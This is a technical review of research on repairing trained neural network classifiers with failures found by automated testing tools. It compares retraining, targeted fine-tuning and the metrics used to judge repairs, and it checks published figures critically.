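# Repairing deep neural networks with the failures that automated tests find

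## What counts as a failure and a repair in a trained neural network?

A deep neural network is a computer program that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. They choose a general structure, collect examples of the right behaviour, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the structure until its outputs mostly match the examples. These networks sort photographs, read traffic signs and help interpret medical scans, and all of them make mistakes. From about 2017, software engineers began building tools that look for these mistakes automatically, much as testing tools look for bugs in ordinary code. Neural network repair is the next step. It changes a trained network to correct particular wrong answers, with the aim of leaving the right answers unchanged.

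Most research on repair deals with classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. Their neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed transformation and passes the result to the next layer. In *Arachne*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) proposed repairing a network by searching for better values for a handful of its weights. One of the networks they studied was a very small classifier for pictures of clothes, with 784 input pixels, a single layer of 100 neurons and ten possible labels. Even this network has 79,400 weights.

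Training sets the weights. It needs labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. For classifiers the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves each weight a short step the other way:

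new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient for that weight

The training procedure makes many passes through the data. Retraining means running the procedure again, usually on a changed set of examples. Fine-tuning means continuing from the existing weights with small steps.

A network can do well on its training examples and much worse on other inputs. One of Sohn and colleagues' simpler networks, for classifying small photographs of ten kinds of object, reached 90.74% accuracy on its training data and 72.49% on unseen images. Researchers therefore split their labelled inputs. You, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared 16 repair methods in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, a paper for the ICSE software-engineering conference of April 2026. For handwritten digits, they used 54,000 images for training, 6,000 for validation, 5,000 for repair and 5,000 for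 the final test. Researchers compute gradients on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of a network, such as several attempts at repair. A repair method may use the failures and correct cases in the repair set. The last 5,000 images are the held-out set, which researchers use only to judge the result.

Some earlier papers did not keep these sets apart. According to You et al., they repaired networks with part of the test set, or used the test set where they should have used a validation set. Either practice makes the repair look better than it is. Papers also name the sets differently. Sohn et al. split the test set in half and repaired with the half they called the validation set, which You et al. would call a repair set. They had also chosen the starting network by its accuracy on the whole test set, so the other half had influenced that choice, though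 the search for a patch never used it.

### Finding failures

A failure is an input on which the trained network gives a wrong output. A testing tool starts from seeds, which are ordinary inputs with known right answers, and makes small changes to them, such as different lighting or simulated rain. Some tools use coverage to guide the search, keeping a changed image if it activates neurons that no earlier test activated. Others compute gradients with respect to the pixels instead of the weights and use them to push the image towards a different answer. The tool then needs a test oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is wrong when no human has labelled the new image. One kind of oracle runs several networks built for the same task and reports any image on which they disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. Another kind, called a metamorphic oracle, checks a relation that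 ought to hold. For example, light rain does not change what a stop sign means, so the label should stay the same. Both kinds are sometimes wrong, because networks can agree on a wrong answer, and heavy enough rain makes the sign unreadable for people as well.

Much repair research does without this machinery. Sohn and colleagues, and You and colleagues, took their failures from ordinary labelled inputs that the network got wrong. The label then determines what counts as a failure, though some labels are themselves uncertain. Sohn and colleagues also repaired a network that sorts tweets about airlines into positive, negative and neutral, using a dataset that records how confident the human labellers were. The repair mostly fixed errors on tweets whose labellers had been confident, and the labellers' confidence was low on the errors that remained. Sohn and colleagues saw this as a point in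 favour of their method, since it left only the ambiguous cases wrong. It also means that some inputs counted as failures are ones on which people might disagree too.

### Whether a trained network has faults

In ordinary software, a bug is a mistake that someone wrote into the code, such as "less than" where the specification needed "less than or equal to", and correcting that line fixes every input that reaches it. A trained network has no such line, and some rate of error is a normal result of training. One photograph classifier in You and colleagues' study had an accuracy of 86.22% before any repair, so it misclassified roughly 690 of its 5,000 test images, yet they had chosen it as a model with satisfactory performance.

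It is unclear what the word "fault" refers to in a neural network. Sohn and colleagues note that some faults are developer mistakes, as in code, such as choosing the wrong kind of layer. But the misbehaviour that their method targets is "actually anticipated due to the nature of machine learning", and they say that they use the word "fault" for convenience, without meaning to settle whether networks have faults. In the methods that You and colleagues selected, a fault is an incorrect prediction. That definition is simple, but it leaves no separate word for whatever in the weights, the data or the structure might have caused the error.

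Many repair methods begin with localisation, the choice of which weights or neurons to change. Nobody can check a localisation method against natural errors, because nobody knows which weights or neurons cause them. Sohn and colleagues therefore planted faults. They randomly picked one of the influential weights, added noise to it until the network's label changed for at least 0.1% of the test inputs, and then checked whether their method ranked that weight as suspicious, which it did almost perfectly. But as they concede, several weights jointly produce a wrong answer in practice, so a single planted fault is much easier to find. Finding it is weak evidence that natural failures come from any particular place in the network.

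The word "fault" fits the code that trains a network far better than it fits the trained model. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023) studies mistakes such as an unsuitable activation function or too large a learning rate, which a developer corrects in the source code before training again. Repair of a trained model instead changes the finished weights or structure. Even in training code, the link between fault and failure is loose, because retraining can lead to varying results (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*).

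Repair methods for trained models still have to assume a cause for the failures, and the usual classification follows these assumptions. You et al. collected 36 methods and sorted them by how much of the network each one may change. Model-level methods (11 of the 36) assume that the training data fell short, so they add or select data and then retrain or fine-tune the model, which can change every weight. Layer-level methods (another 11) assume that a layer is badly trained or that the structure is poor. They change that layer or attach a small extra network that corrects the output for inputs near the failures. Neuron-level methods (the remaining 14) assume that a few neurons or weights are at fault and change only those. Arachne, a neuron-level method, changed fewer than eight of the clothes classifier's 79,400 weights on average. The patch is the set of new weight values or the small added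 network.

These assumptions make a method possible, but a successful repair does not confirm them. If a search over eight weights corrects a wrong label, the result shows that adjusting those weights can correct it, but retraining on better data might have corrected it too.

### Counting what a repair fixes and breaks

You and colleagues define fixing as altering a network, given a set of mispredictions, to try to make it perform correctly on that set. The measurements matter more than this definition because it sets no condition on any other input. A network that got all fifty photographs in a set right but lost half of its earlier abilities would satisfy it.

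Three rates do most of the work. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong inputs, in some stated set, that are right after the repair. The break rate is the share of previously right inputs that are wrong afterwards. The negative flip rate counts the same newly broken inputs, but as a share of all inputs, right and wrong together. If all of them refer to the same set, they fix the change in accuracy exactly:

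change in accuracy = (1 − old accuracy) × repair rate − negative flip rate

If a network is correct on 900 of 1,000 inputs, a repair rate of 20% means that the repair fixes 20 of the 100 errors. A negative flip rate of 2%, measured over all 1,000 inputs, means that it also causes errors on 20 inputs the network previously got right.

| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (900) | 880 | 20 |
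| Wrong before (100) | 20 | 80 |

Accuracy is 90% both before and after the repair, although 40 answers have changed. Someone who compares only accuracy would conclude that the repair did nothing. But this may be the worst outcome for someone who uses the system every day, because they had learned where the old version went wrong. You et al. give the example of doctors who are used to one version of a diagnostic model and misdiagnose patients when an update fails in unfamiliar places.

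The same arithmetic makes accurate networks hard to repair, because even a small break rate can outweigh the repairs. The negative flip rate equals the old accuracy times the break rate, so in the example a break rate of only 2.2% cancels a repair rate of 20%. A network with 99% accuracy makes 10 errors on 1,000 inputs. A 20% repair rate fixes 2 of them, and breaking 2 of the 990 correct predictions, about 0.2%, cancels that gain.

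The identity also helps to check published figures. You and colleagues' printed formula for the repair rate divides by all test inputs, but their results cannot be on that scale. They report a repair rate of 22.54% for a method called DeepRepair on handwritten digits, when the original network was wrong on only 2.10% of the images. The figure works as a share of the wrong inputs: 2.10% × 22.54% is a gain of 0.47 points, a negative flip rate of 0.37% cancels most of that, and the remaining 0.10 points agrees, up to rounding, with the reported rise from 97.90% to 98.01%. Sohn and colleagues give two different break rates for one experiment on photographs, 0.3% in the text and 3.1% in the table. The network was right on about 7,250 of 10,000 images, and the repair fixed 7.4% of the rest, or about 200. Only the table's figure, which means about 225 broken images, roughly fits the small net loss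 that they report. With 0.3%, the network would have gained about 180 correct answers.

All of these rates count every mistake equally, so mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit counts the same as confusing parking rules. Sohn and colleagues cite the contrast between these mistakes as a reason for targeted repair, even if it somewhat lowers overall accuracy.

### Patches that pass only their own tests

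A repair rate also depends on which failures it is measured on. The rate on the repair set, the failures used to make the repair, shows whether the method fixed the examples it was given, while the rate on held-out failures of the same kind shows whether the fix generalizes. An overfitted repair scores well on the repair set and poorly on the held-out failures. Concern about overfitted repairs comes from automated program repair, an older field in which tools edit source code until it passes a set of tests.

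*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) examined how far such patches could be trusted. The study used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in a beginners' course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that a tool for analysing code paths generated from a model solution. Smith and colleagues let two repair programs use one set and tested the patches on the other. GenProg, the better known of the two, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, then breeds new variants from those that pass more tests. It found a patch for about 60% of the programs it tried. By construction, every patch passed all the tests used to build it, but the median patch passed only 75.0% of the independent tests, and the mean was 68.7%.

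Programs that had passed most of their tests before the repair did worst in relative terms, because the tools were about as likely to break behaviour as to fix it. This is the small-pool problem in another kind of software. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the students. The programs were 13 to 24 lines long and written by novices, chosen because few larger programs come with two thorough test suites, so the exact percentages may not hold for other software.

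Later work supports the general finding more consistently than the percentages. Le, Thung and colleagues reported in 2018 that overfitting also occurs in semantics-based repair, where tools derive a patch from an analysis of the program's meaning instead of trying random edits. *ComPass* (2026) still treats overfitting as a central obstacle, and cites work from 2015 in which most of the patches that passed their tests were wrong. However, *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a more recent analysis of several tools, which concluded that the problem may be smaller than people had assumed. Overfitting also persists in patches written by language models, and in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) it accounts for 16.38% of the models' flawed repairs. Because that figure is a share of flawed repairs, it does not show how often a patch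 that passes its tests is wrong.

For neural networks, the repair set corresponds to the tests and the held-out set to the independent suite. *ComPass* counts a patch as correct if it is equivalent in meaning to the fix the developer intended, but a trained network has no intended fix to compare with. Held-out inputs are therefore the main evidence that a repair is correct, unless someone can prove a property of the repaired network.

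Smith and colleagues also swapped the two sets of tests, having the tools build patches with the machine-generated tests and then checking the patches against the instructor's tests. Both tools produced much worse patches this way. Inputs from network-testing tools are also machine-generated. A photograph with synthetic rain is very different from a test case for a C program, so the result may not carry over to neural networks, but it is a reason to check whether a network retrained on generated failures also improves on other inputs.

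## Does retraining on inputs generated by testing tools improve a network?

The makers of testing tools first tried retraining networks on the failures they found. Each failure needs a label before training can compute a loss. The developers add the labelled failures to the original training data, train the network for a few more epochs (passes through the data) and measure its performance again.

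Most tools reuse the seed's label, assuming that a small change to a picture of a 5 leaves it a 5. A tool that runs several networks can instead use the label that most of them predict. Both methods avoid manual labelling, but both can produce wrong labels. Hu, Guo and colleagues reported in 2022 that retraining on the original data plus selected new inputs worked better than retraining on the new inputs alone. Training only on difficult inputs does nothing to preserve the network's answers on other inputs.

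The meaning of a reported gain depends on which inputs the developers use to measure it. Accuracy on ordinary, unmodified images (clean accuracy) can fall while accuracy on new images from the generator used for retraining rises. Extra training sometimes improves a network by itself, so a gain also needs a control in which the same network is trained for the same number of extra epochs, with the same number of added inputs from a source that takes less work to produce them.

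### The first experiments, in 2017

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, built a tool that starts from an image on which several networks agree, such as a red car, and picks one of the networks to push off course. It changes the pixels step by step to raise this score:

score = other networks' confidence in "car" − λ₁ × chosen network's confidence in "car" + λ₂ × output of a neuron that no test has yet activated

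The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The last term raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output has passed a threshold on at least one test. Pei and colleagues allowed only certain changes, such as darker lighting or a rectangle that blocks part of the view.

DeepXplore tested retraining on three versions of LeNet, a small, old network design for reading handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images. It added 100 of its generated images, labelled by majority vote, to the training set and trained for five more epochs. For comparison, it did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause a mistake. The networks retrained on DeepXplore's images gained 1–3% more accuracy on average than the others.

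The control for the number of inputs is sound, and better than in much of the later work. The size of the gain is harder to accept, since the new images made up only about one in 600 of the training set. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepXplore's evaluation as measuring accuracy on the validation set, and its own LeNet-5 already classified 99.02% of test images of the same kind correctly. Such a network can gain less than one point, so an advantage of three points would require less accurate starting networks or harder test images. Pei and colleagues called their evidence on fixing networks preliminary.

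Pei and colleagues also tried using failures to find bad training data. They trained one LeNet on correct labels and another on a copy of the data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. DeepXplore then generated images that one network classified as a 9 and the other as a 1, and the researchers searched for the training images most similar to these. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. However, the researchers had planted the errors themselves and had a network trained on correct labels for comparison. A developer with a naturally flawed dataset does not have such a network.

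In *DeepTest* (2017), Tian and colleagues tested networks that steer a car from camera images. Such a network outputs a steering angle, so its error is measured as the mean squared difference from the angle a human driver chose. They used a metamorphic oracle, which checks that the angle for a foggy or rainy version of an image stays close to the angle for the original. This check flagged 6,339 errors across three driving networks, and Tian and colleagues judged 130 to be false alarms on inspection.

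They then made rain and fog versions of the images from one recording and added a random 66% of the altered images to the original training data of one network, Epoch. They tested the network on the remaining 34% and on the unmodified versions of those images.

| Mean squared error | Original images | Fog versions | Rain versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

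The headline claim that retraining improves accuracy by up to 46% comes from the fall from 0.13 to 0.07. The network also did slightly better on clean images. Tian and colleagues reported no control network trained on an equal number of other images. They also chose the added images at random, whether or not the network had steered wrongly on them, so neither the oracle nor the coverage-guided search contributed to the gain. In effect, the experiment tests ordinary data augmentation, the old practice of adding altered copies of training images.

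The random split is another weakness. Frames from one drive look very similar, so the network trained on many images that closely resembled its test images. After retraining, its steering error was lower in synthetic rain (0.07) than in the original weather (0.09). Real rain is unlikely to make steering easier, so it is more likely that the network had become familiar with the rain and fog versions of this particular drive.

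### Choosing inputs for their value in training

In *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020) moved input generation into the training procedure. Fuzzing means automatically producing many mutated inputs. Their tool, Sensei, looks for the most suitable variant of each training image with a genetic search, which mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best. A second version, Sensei-SA, also skips the search for images judged unlikely to benefit. The approach was motivated by program repair. Gao and colleagues compare a network that fails on slightly altered inputs to a patch that passes only the tests it was written to pass, because in both cases the examples are an incomplete specification.

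Tests on 15 networks and five sets of images compared Sensei with the best existing augmentation method, which is harder to beat than an unmodified network. Sensei raised robust accuracy, which counts correct answers on altered images, on all 15 networks, by 5.5% on average and 11.9% at most. The Sensei-SA variant cut average training time by 25% and still improved robust accuracy. This is good evidence that search finds better training inputs than simpler augmentation does, at least for the alterations tested. It is weaker evidence about repair, because Sensei works while a network is training and does not start from the known failures of a finished one.

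RobOT does start from a finished network. Wang and colleagues pointed out that finding a failure does not by itself improve a neural network, since the benefit depends on what retraining does with the test. They therefore ranked the tests by a measure based on the loss. For an altered image within distance ε of its seed, the measure is

FOL = ε × length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels

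When the first-order loss (FOL) is close to zero, the loss has levelled off, which suggests that the search has found about the worst image in that neighbourhood. One selection strategy takes half its images from each end of the FOL ranking, and another samples evenly across the range.

Wang and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, clothes and house numbers, and the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They generated tests with three coverage-guided tools (DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT) and two adversarial attacks, FGSM and PGD. FGSM changes the pixels in a single step along the gradient, while PGD, the stronger attack, takes ten smaller steps. They used loss to select between 1% and 10% of the tests for retraining, and compared this with retraining on the same number selected by DeepGini, an earlier method that picks the images on which a network is least certain. They measured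 accuracy on 20,000 adversarial images made with the same two attacks and settings. Loss-based selection improved accuracy more than DeepGini in almost every case. Its average gain was 30% to 85% larger, depending on which tools had generated the tests.

The comparison with DeepGini has an equal budget, but Wang and colleagues did not include a random selection of the same size. They measured clean accuracy, and they also ran tests from the three coverage-guided tools on the networks trained on attack images. The last three columns average over the selection methods.

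| Images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | On DeepXplore's tests | On DLFuzz's tests | On ADAPT's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.02% | 98.95% | 80.14% | 72.24% | 76.21% |
| Clothes | 90.70% | 90.63% | 44.56% | 33.58% | 43.32% |
| House numbers | 88.84% | 87.13% | 34.55% | 31.00% | 24.46% |
| Photographs | 90.39% | 90.13% | 19.44% | 13.93% | 17.64% |

Clean accuracy fell slightly on all four networks, though the 1.71-point drop on house numbers means about 445 more errors on the 26,032 test images. The networks also did noticeably worse on the other tools' tests than on images from the attacks they had trained on, and the photograph classifier got more than four in five of the other tools' tests wrong. Wang and colleagues concluded that retraining needs more varied tests than adversarial images alone.

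The main measurement is also in doubt. Wang and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under an attack on the network being tested, but they describe making one set of adversarial images for each dataset. If they made those images by attacking the original network, the test was easier for the retrained networks than a direct attack on them would have been.

Another approach is to select inputs on which the network is uncertain. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) chose inputs on which the network's top probability was low, or on which its answers varied when they switched off random neurons. The gain in accuracy from retraining on these inputs was up to 80% larger than from retraining on randomly selected inputs on one dataset, and up to 29% larger on the other. These figures are for the best of their measures, and they are relative to the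 gain from random selection, so a large percentage can mean few extra correct answers.

Hu and colleagues found that none of the selection measures they compared was best under every change in data they tried, although their own measure, which takes such changes into account, did better than the rest. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) recommends the inputs that differ most from the training data for finding a classifier's failures, but a diverse set for retraining it with a generous budget. A set rich in failures is therefore not necessarily the best one for retraining.

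### Whether higher coverage means a larger gain

DeepXplore, DeepTest and many later tools search for inputs that raise coverage. Their developers hope that tests which reach more of the network will also be more useful for retraining. Ma and colleagues noted that DeepTest had given no empirical evidence that neuron coverage is a guide to challenging inputs. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the wider assumption on a large scale in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

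They trained 25 networks of 14 designs on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked each network in three ways, added the successful adversarial images to the training data and retrained, once for each attack. This made 75 retrained networks and 100 in all. For these they computed 25 measures:

- Eight were coverage criteria. Neuron coverage and five refinements of it record which neurons, or which ranges of their output, the tests reach, and two "surprise" criteria measure how far a test's neuron outputs lie from those of the training data.
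- Two were measures of robustness. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, and the CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer.
- Fifteen described the attacks and the retraining (the "defence"). They include the share of attacks that succeed, the visibility of the changes, the change in clean accuracy, and the shares of answers that retraining corrects and spoils.

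Dong and colleagues then calculated how closely the measures rise and fall together, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Neuron coverage on the ordinary test images had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were if anything slightly less robust. They also compared the increase in coverage from the new tests with the increase in robustness after retraining. The only significant correlation was for one criterion on the photographs, and it was negative.

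Their abstract's conclusion that "improving coverage does not help improve the robustness" is too strong, because a correlation over 42 digit classifiers and 33 photograph classifiers could miss a weak benefit. The added images also came from attacks, not from coverage-guided tools. The study shows that tests which happened to add more coverage did not help more, but it does not directly compare a coverage-guided set with an unguided set of the same size. RobOT's results are consistent with the abstract's conclusion, though. On digits, clothes and house numbers, retraining on adversarial images often improved robustness more than retraining on images from any of the three coverage-guided tools. That comparison favours the adversarial images, because the final test also consisted of adversarial images.

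Dong and colleagues suggest two reasons for their result. Neuron coverage may be too weak a criterion to separate good tests from poor ones, because a few inputs are enough to reach high coverage. Training also involves much randomness, so a retrained network can differ a good deal from the original. More encouragingly, photograph classifiers that kept more of the original network's correct behaviour through retraining also tended to gain more robustness. This correlation was moderate and did not hold for digit classifiers. Researchers have continued to build coverage-guided tools, and *FuzzInsight* (2026) concerns the trade-off between their efficiency and effectiveness.

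### Wrong labels and unsuitable images

Retraining relies on each added image showing something the network should recognise and having the right label. Riccio and Tonella (2022) used 220 human assessors to check both conditions in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They ran five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative network, which can produce new images that resemble the training data. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and bends them.

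Two assessors looked at each image and judged whether it showed anything from the task and, if so, what. The table excludes images on which they disagreed. For each generator, it gives the share of valid images that still showed the same thing as the seed.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 50% | 95% |
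| Sinvad | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 9% | not tested |

On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. Sinvad turned a 5 into a convincing 1 and counted a failure because the network no longer answered "5", although "1" was the right answer. The samples were small, with 100 images per tool for each digit task and 20 for the photographs, and every seed was a 5 or a pizza, so the exact rates may differ for other classes. Riccio and Tonella also altered DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network, without the vote.

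They did not retrain any network, but the loss indicates how such images would affect training. Suppose a network correctly gives the new image a probability of 0.9 for "1" and 0.01 for "5". The loss would be about 0.1 with the label 1, but it is about 4.6 with the seed's label, 5, so training on the image would push the weights strongly in the wrong direction. A selection method that favours high loss would tend to pick such images first. RobOT reduces this risk by keeping each test within a small distance of its seed, where the seed's label is likely to remain correct.

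An image can also be unsuitable because it lies outside the distribution of the training data, meaning roughly that it is unlike anything the network should be expected to handle. Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Cats are not fish*, reported that testing and retraining that took the distribution into account beat retraining that did not by up to 21.5%. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, describes a similar experiment. He scored how unfamiliar each generated image was to the network, and called it out-of-distribution if its score exceeded that of 99% of the training images. When neuron coverage guided the testing, this check cut the errors found on CIFAR-10 photographs from 24,646 to 10,983. With a finer coverage criterion, it cut the errors by only about a tenth.

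Berend then retrained networks on the original data plus 10,000 generated errors, and tested them on 2,000 other generated errors. When the added errors were in-distribution, accuracy was 10.05% higher than with randomly chosen errors. When they were all out-of-distribution, accuracy fell by 54.62% on average. All three conditions added the same number of errors, so the differences came from which errors were chosen. The test images were also generated errors, so neither figure measures accuracy on clean images.

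Filtering by distribution does not solve the label problem, however. Riccio and Tonella ran two automatic validators, which judge an image by how well a network trained on the original data can reconstruct it. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers because the images looked like real house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones had kept their label. The validators also rejected nearly two thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, mostly because the background was no longer black, although human assessors could easily read most of them. A developer who filtered with these validators would throw away many real failures and keep many false ones. Overall, the validators agreed with the assessors on 78% of images.

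### Retraining results from 2025

Newer work also retrains networks on generated inputs, but with better generators. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) ranked adversarial inputs by how likely they were to be useful and retrained on the highest-ranked ones. It measured accuracy on a randomly chosen tenth of the same generated data, so its results apply to further inputs from the same source. Its method usually gave the largest improvement, but in some cases accuracy fell after retraining. Among the rival rankings, those based on the network's internal behavior did better than those based only on its outputs. The better group included neuron boundary coverage, which fits poorly with the 2019 finding, though the 2025 experiment measured accuracy on generated inputs and not the robustness scores that Dong and colleagues used.

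*DILLEMA* (2025) combines a language model with an image-generating model to make altered test images. Researchers added these images to the ImageNet training data and trained a ResNet18 network for 90 epochs. Accuracy rose by 52.27% on the altered tests and by 20.19% on the original ones. On a driving dataset, where the task was to mark which parts of a scene are road, vehicles and so on, the average overlap between the marked and true regions rose from 85.32% to 88.76% on the original images and from 72.45% to 80.32% on the altered ones. The gains on original images make these results more valuable than most. But the comparison is with the network before retraining, and a 20% improvement on ordinary ImageNet photographs is so large that the original network may not have been trained for long enough.

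*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) uses a stricter test on clean data, for a network that labels types of terrain in pictures of Mars. The researchers produced test images with a simulator and a generative network that makes the simulator's output look realistic. They added the images from one test run to the training part of AI4Mars, a set of labelled Mars pictures, and trained the network for 100 more epochs. They then scored it on the test part of AI4Mars, which contains no generated images. They repeated this ten times for each approach, so the result does not depend on a single run. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap score rose by 0.06 for three versions of their method and by 0.05 for a fourth, so the choice of search guidance made little difference here as well. These gains are again relative to the original network. A control network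 trained for the same 100 epochs on the AI4Mars pictures alone would show how much of the gain comes from the generated images.

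## How does fine-tuning aimed at the observed failures work?

A testing tool can produce thousands of failures, but a developer whose network is already in use may have only a few dozen, and fine-tuning on so few alone is risky. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on data with planted wrong labels and split the resulting test failures in half. They then fine-tuned the networks directly on one half, with a penalty that kept the weights from moving far. These networks did better on the other half than networks fine-tuned on a cleaned-up training set, but they did worse on inputs that the original networks had got right, by 6% for handwritten digits and 21% for photographs.

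Most methods that start from a small batch of failures therefore use them to decide which images to add to the training data, how to alter the images already there, which weights to train, or which training examples to remove.

### Weighing failures against correct cases

Fine-tuning that uses both failures and correct cases needs a decision about how much each counts. The simplest loss has one constant, α, between 0 and 1:

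loss = α × average loss on failures + (1 − α) × average loss on correct cases

Suppose a network gives the right label a probability of 0.2 on every failure and 0.9 on every correct case. Repair A raises the probability on the failures to 0.9 but lowers it on the correct cases to 0.7. Repair B raises the probability on the failures only to 0.6 but lowers it on the correct cases only to 0.88. With the usual logarithmic loss and α = 0.5, the loss for repair A is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.357, or 0.23.

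| | Loss with α = 0.5 | Loss with α = 0.1 | Loss with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Repair A | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Repair B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With α = 0.5, repair A has the lowest loss, even though repair B also corrects the failures and does far less harm elsewhere. Repair B corrects them because a label with a probability of 0.6 always ranks first. With α = 0.1, repair B has the lowest loss, and repair A has a higher loss than the unrepaired network.

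A plain average over all inputs gives α = 0.1 for a network with 90% accuracy and α = 0.01 for one with 99% accuracy. In the second case, the unrepaired network has the lowest loss of the three, so a developer who adds failures to the training data in their natural proportion may see hardly any repair. The developer can give the failures more weight by copying them. Nine extra copies of an image raise its weight in the average tenfold. Alternatively, Editable Training, one of the methods that You and colleagues compared, changes the original training objective so that someone can later correct individual answers with less damage to the others.

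### Finding new images that resemble the failures

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method that groups failures by what happened inside the network, then picks new training images that would fall into the same groups. The researchers worked with IEE, a car sensor maker, on networks that estimate where a driver is looking or whether the driver's eyes are closed.

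For each failing image, HUDD computes heatmaps of the internal layers, which record each neuron's relevance, meaning how much it contributed to the answer. HUDD starts from the score of the label that the network chose and works backwards one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and the two neurons feeding it contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The distance between two failing images is the Euclidean distance between their rescaled heatmaps. To cluster the images, HUDD puts each one in its own group and then repeatedly merges groups, favouring merges that keep each group uniform. It sets the number of groups automatically and uses the layer that gives the tightest groups.

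Engineers can look at a few images from each cluster to see what went wrong. For the gaze network, some clusters held images in which the pupil was barely visible, and others held images in which the angle of the eye was close to the boundary between two labels. In another cluster the eyes looked at the middle centre, a direction for which the network had no label. Developers would have to add the missing class before more training data could fix these last failures.

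To retrain the network, HUDD needs the original training data and a pool of new images, which can be unlabelled. The number of images it takes for a cluster is

images for the cluster = 0.3 × test set size × (1 − test accuracy) × cluster's share of the failures

The test set size times the error rate is the number of failures, so the formula comes to 30% of the cluster's size. HUDD selects that many images from the pool, choosing those whose heatmaps lie closest to a member of the cluster, and engineers label only those images. HUDD then copies images at random until every cluster has the same number, so that a rare kind of failure counts as much as a common one. Finally, it continues training from the existing weights on the old and new data together.

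Fahmy and colleagues tried this on six networks and compared it with two baselines that required labelling the same number of images, picked at random from the same pool. One baseline added all of them to the training data, and the other added only those the network got wrong. The table gives test-set accuracy, with the better baseline in each row. Each figure after retraining comes from ten repetitions.

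| Task | Before | Random images | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

The largest gain the paper reports is 30.24 points, on facial landmarks. Fine-tuning on random images from the same pool gained 28.84 points. The landmark and head-position networks had been trained on six simulated faces and were tested on a seventh. The pool added two more faces, so almost any selection from it supplied what the training data lacked. HUDD beat the better baseline by 0.30 to 2.08 points. On gaze direction, HUDD produced a small gain where that baseline produced a small loss.

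Even this margin may overstate HUDD's advantage. HUDD formed its clusters from failures in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues then measured accuracy on the same test set. No test image entered the training data, but HUDD selected new images that resembled failures it would later be scored on, while the random baselines did not. Still, the clusters do seem to be meaningful. For three networks with simulated images, Fahmy and colleagues knew the settings used to generate each image and had listed beforehand which values were likely to cause errors. For gaze direction and head position, nearly nine in ten clusters gathered around one of these values, and for closed eyes 57% did.

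HybridRepair also starts from a pool of unlabelled images and a limited budget for labelling. As You and colleagues describe it, the method traces failures to kinds of image that are rare in the labelled training data. People label new images that would fill these gaps, and the method then fine-tunes the network on them. HUDD instead adds labelled images of the kinds that the network already gets wrong. Both methods need the original training data.

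### Making training images look like the failures

*DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) addresses networks that meet conditions missing from their training data, such as fog or a blurred lens, when the developer has some failures but no program that can simulate the condition to produce more images. It uses style transfer, which redraws one picture with the look of another while keeping its content. For example, redrawing a clear training photograph of a dog in the style of a foggy failure produces a picture of a dog in fog. The original label still applies, so nobody has to label the new picture.

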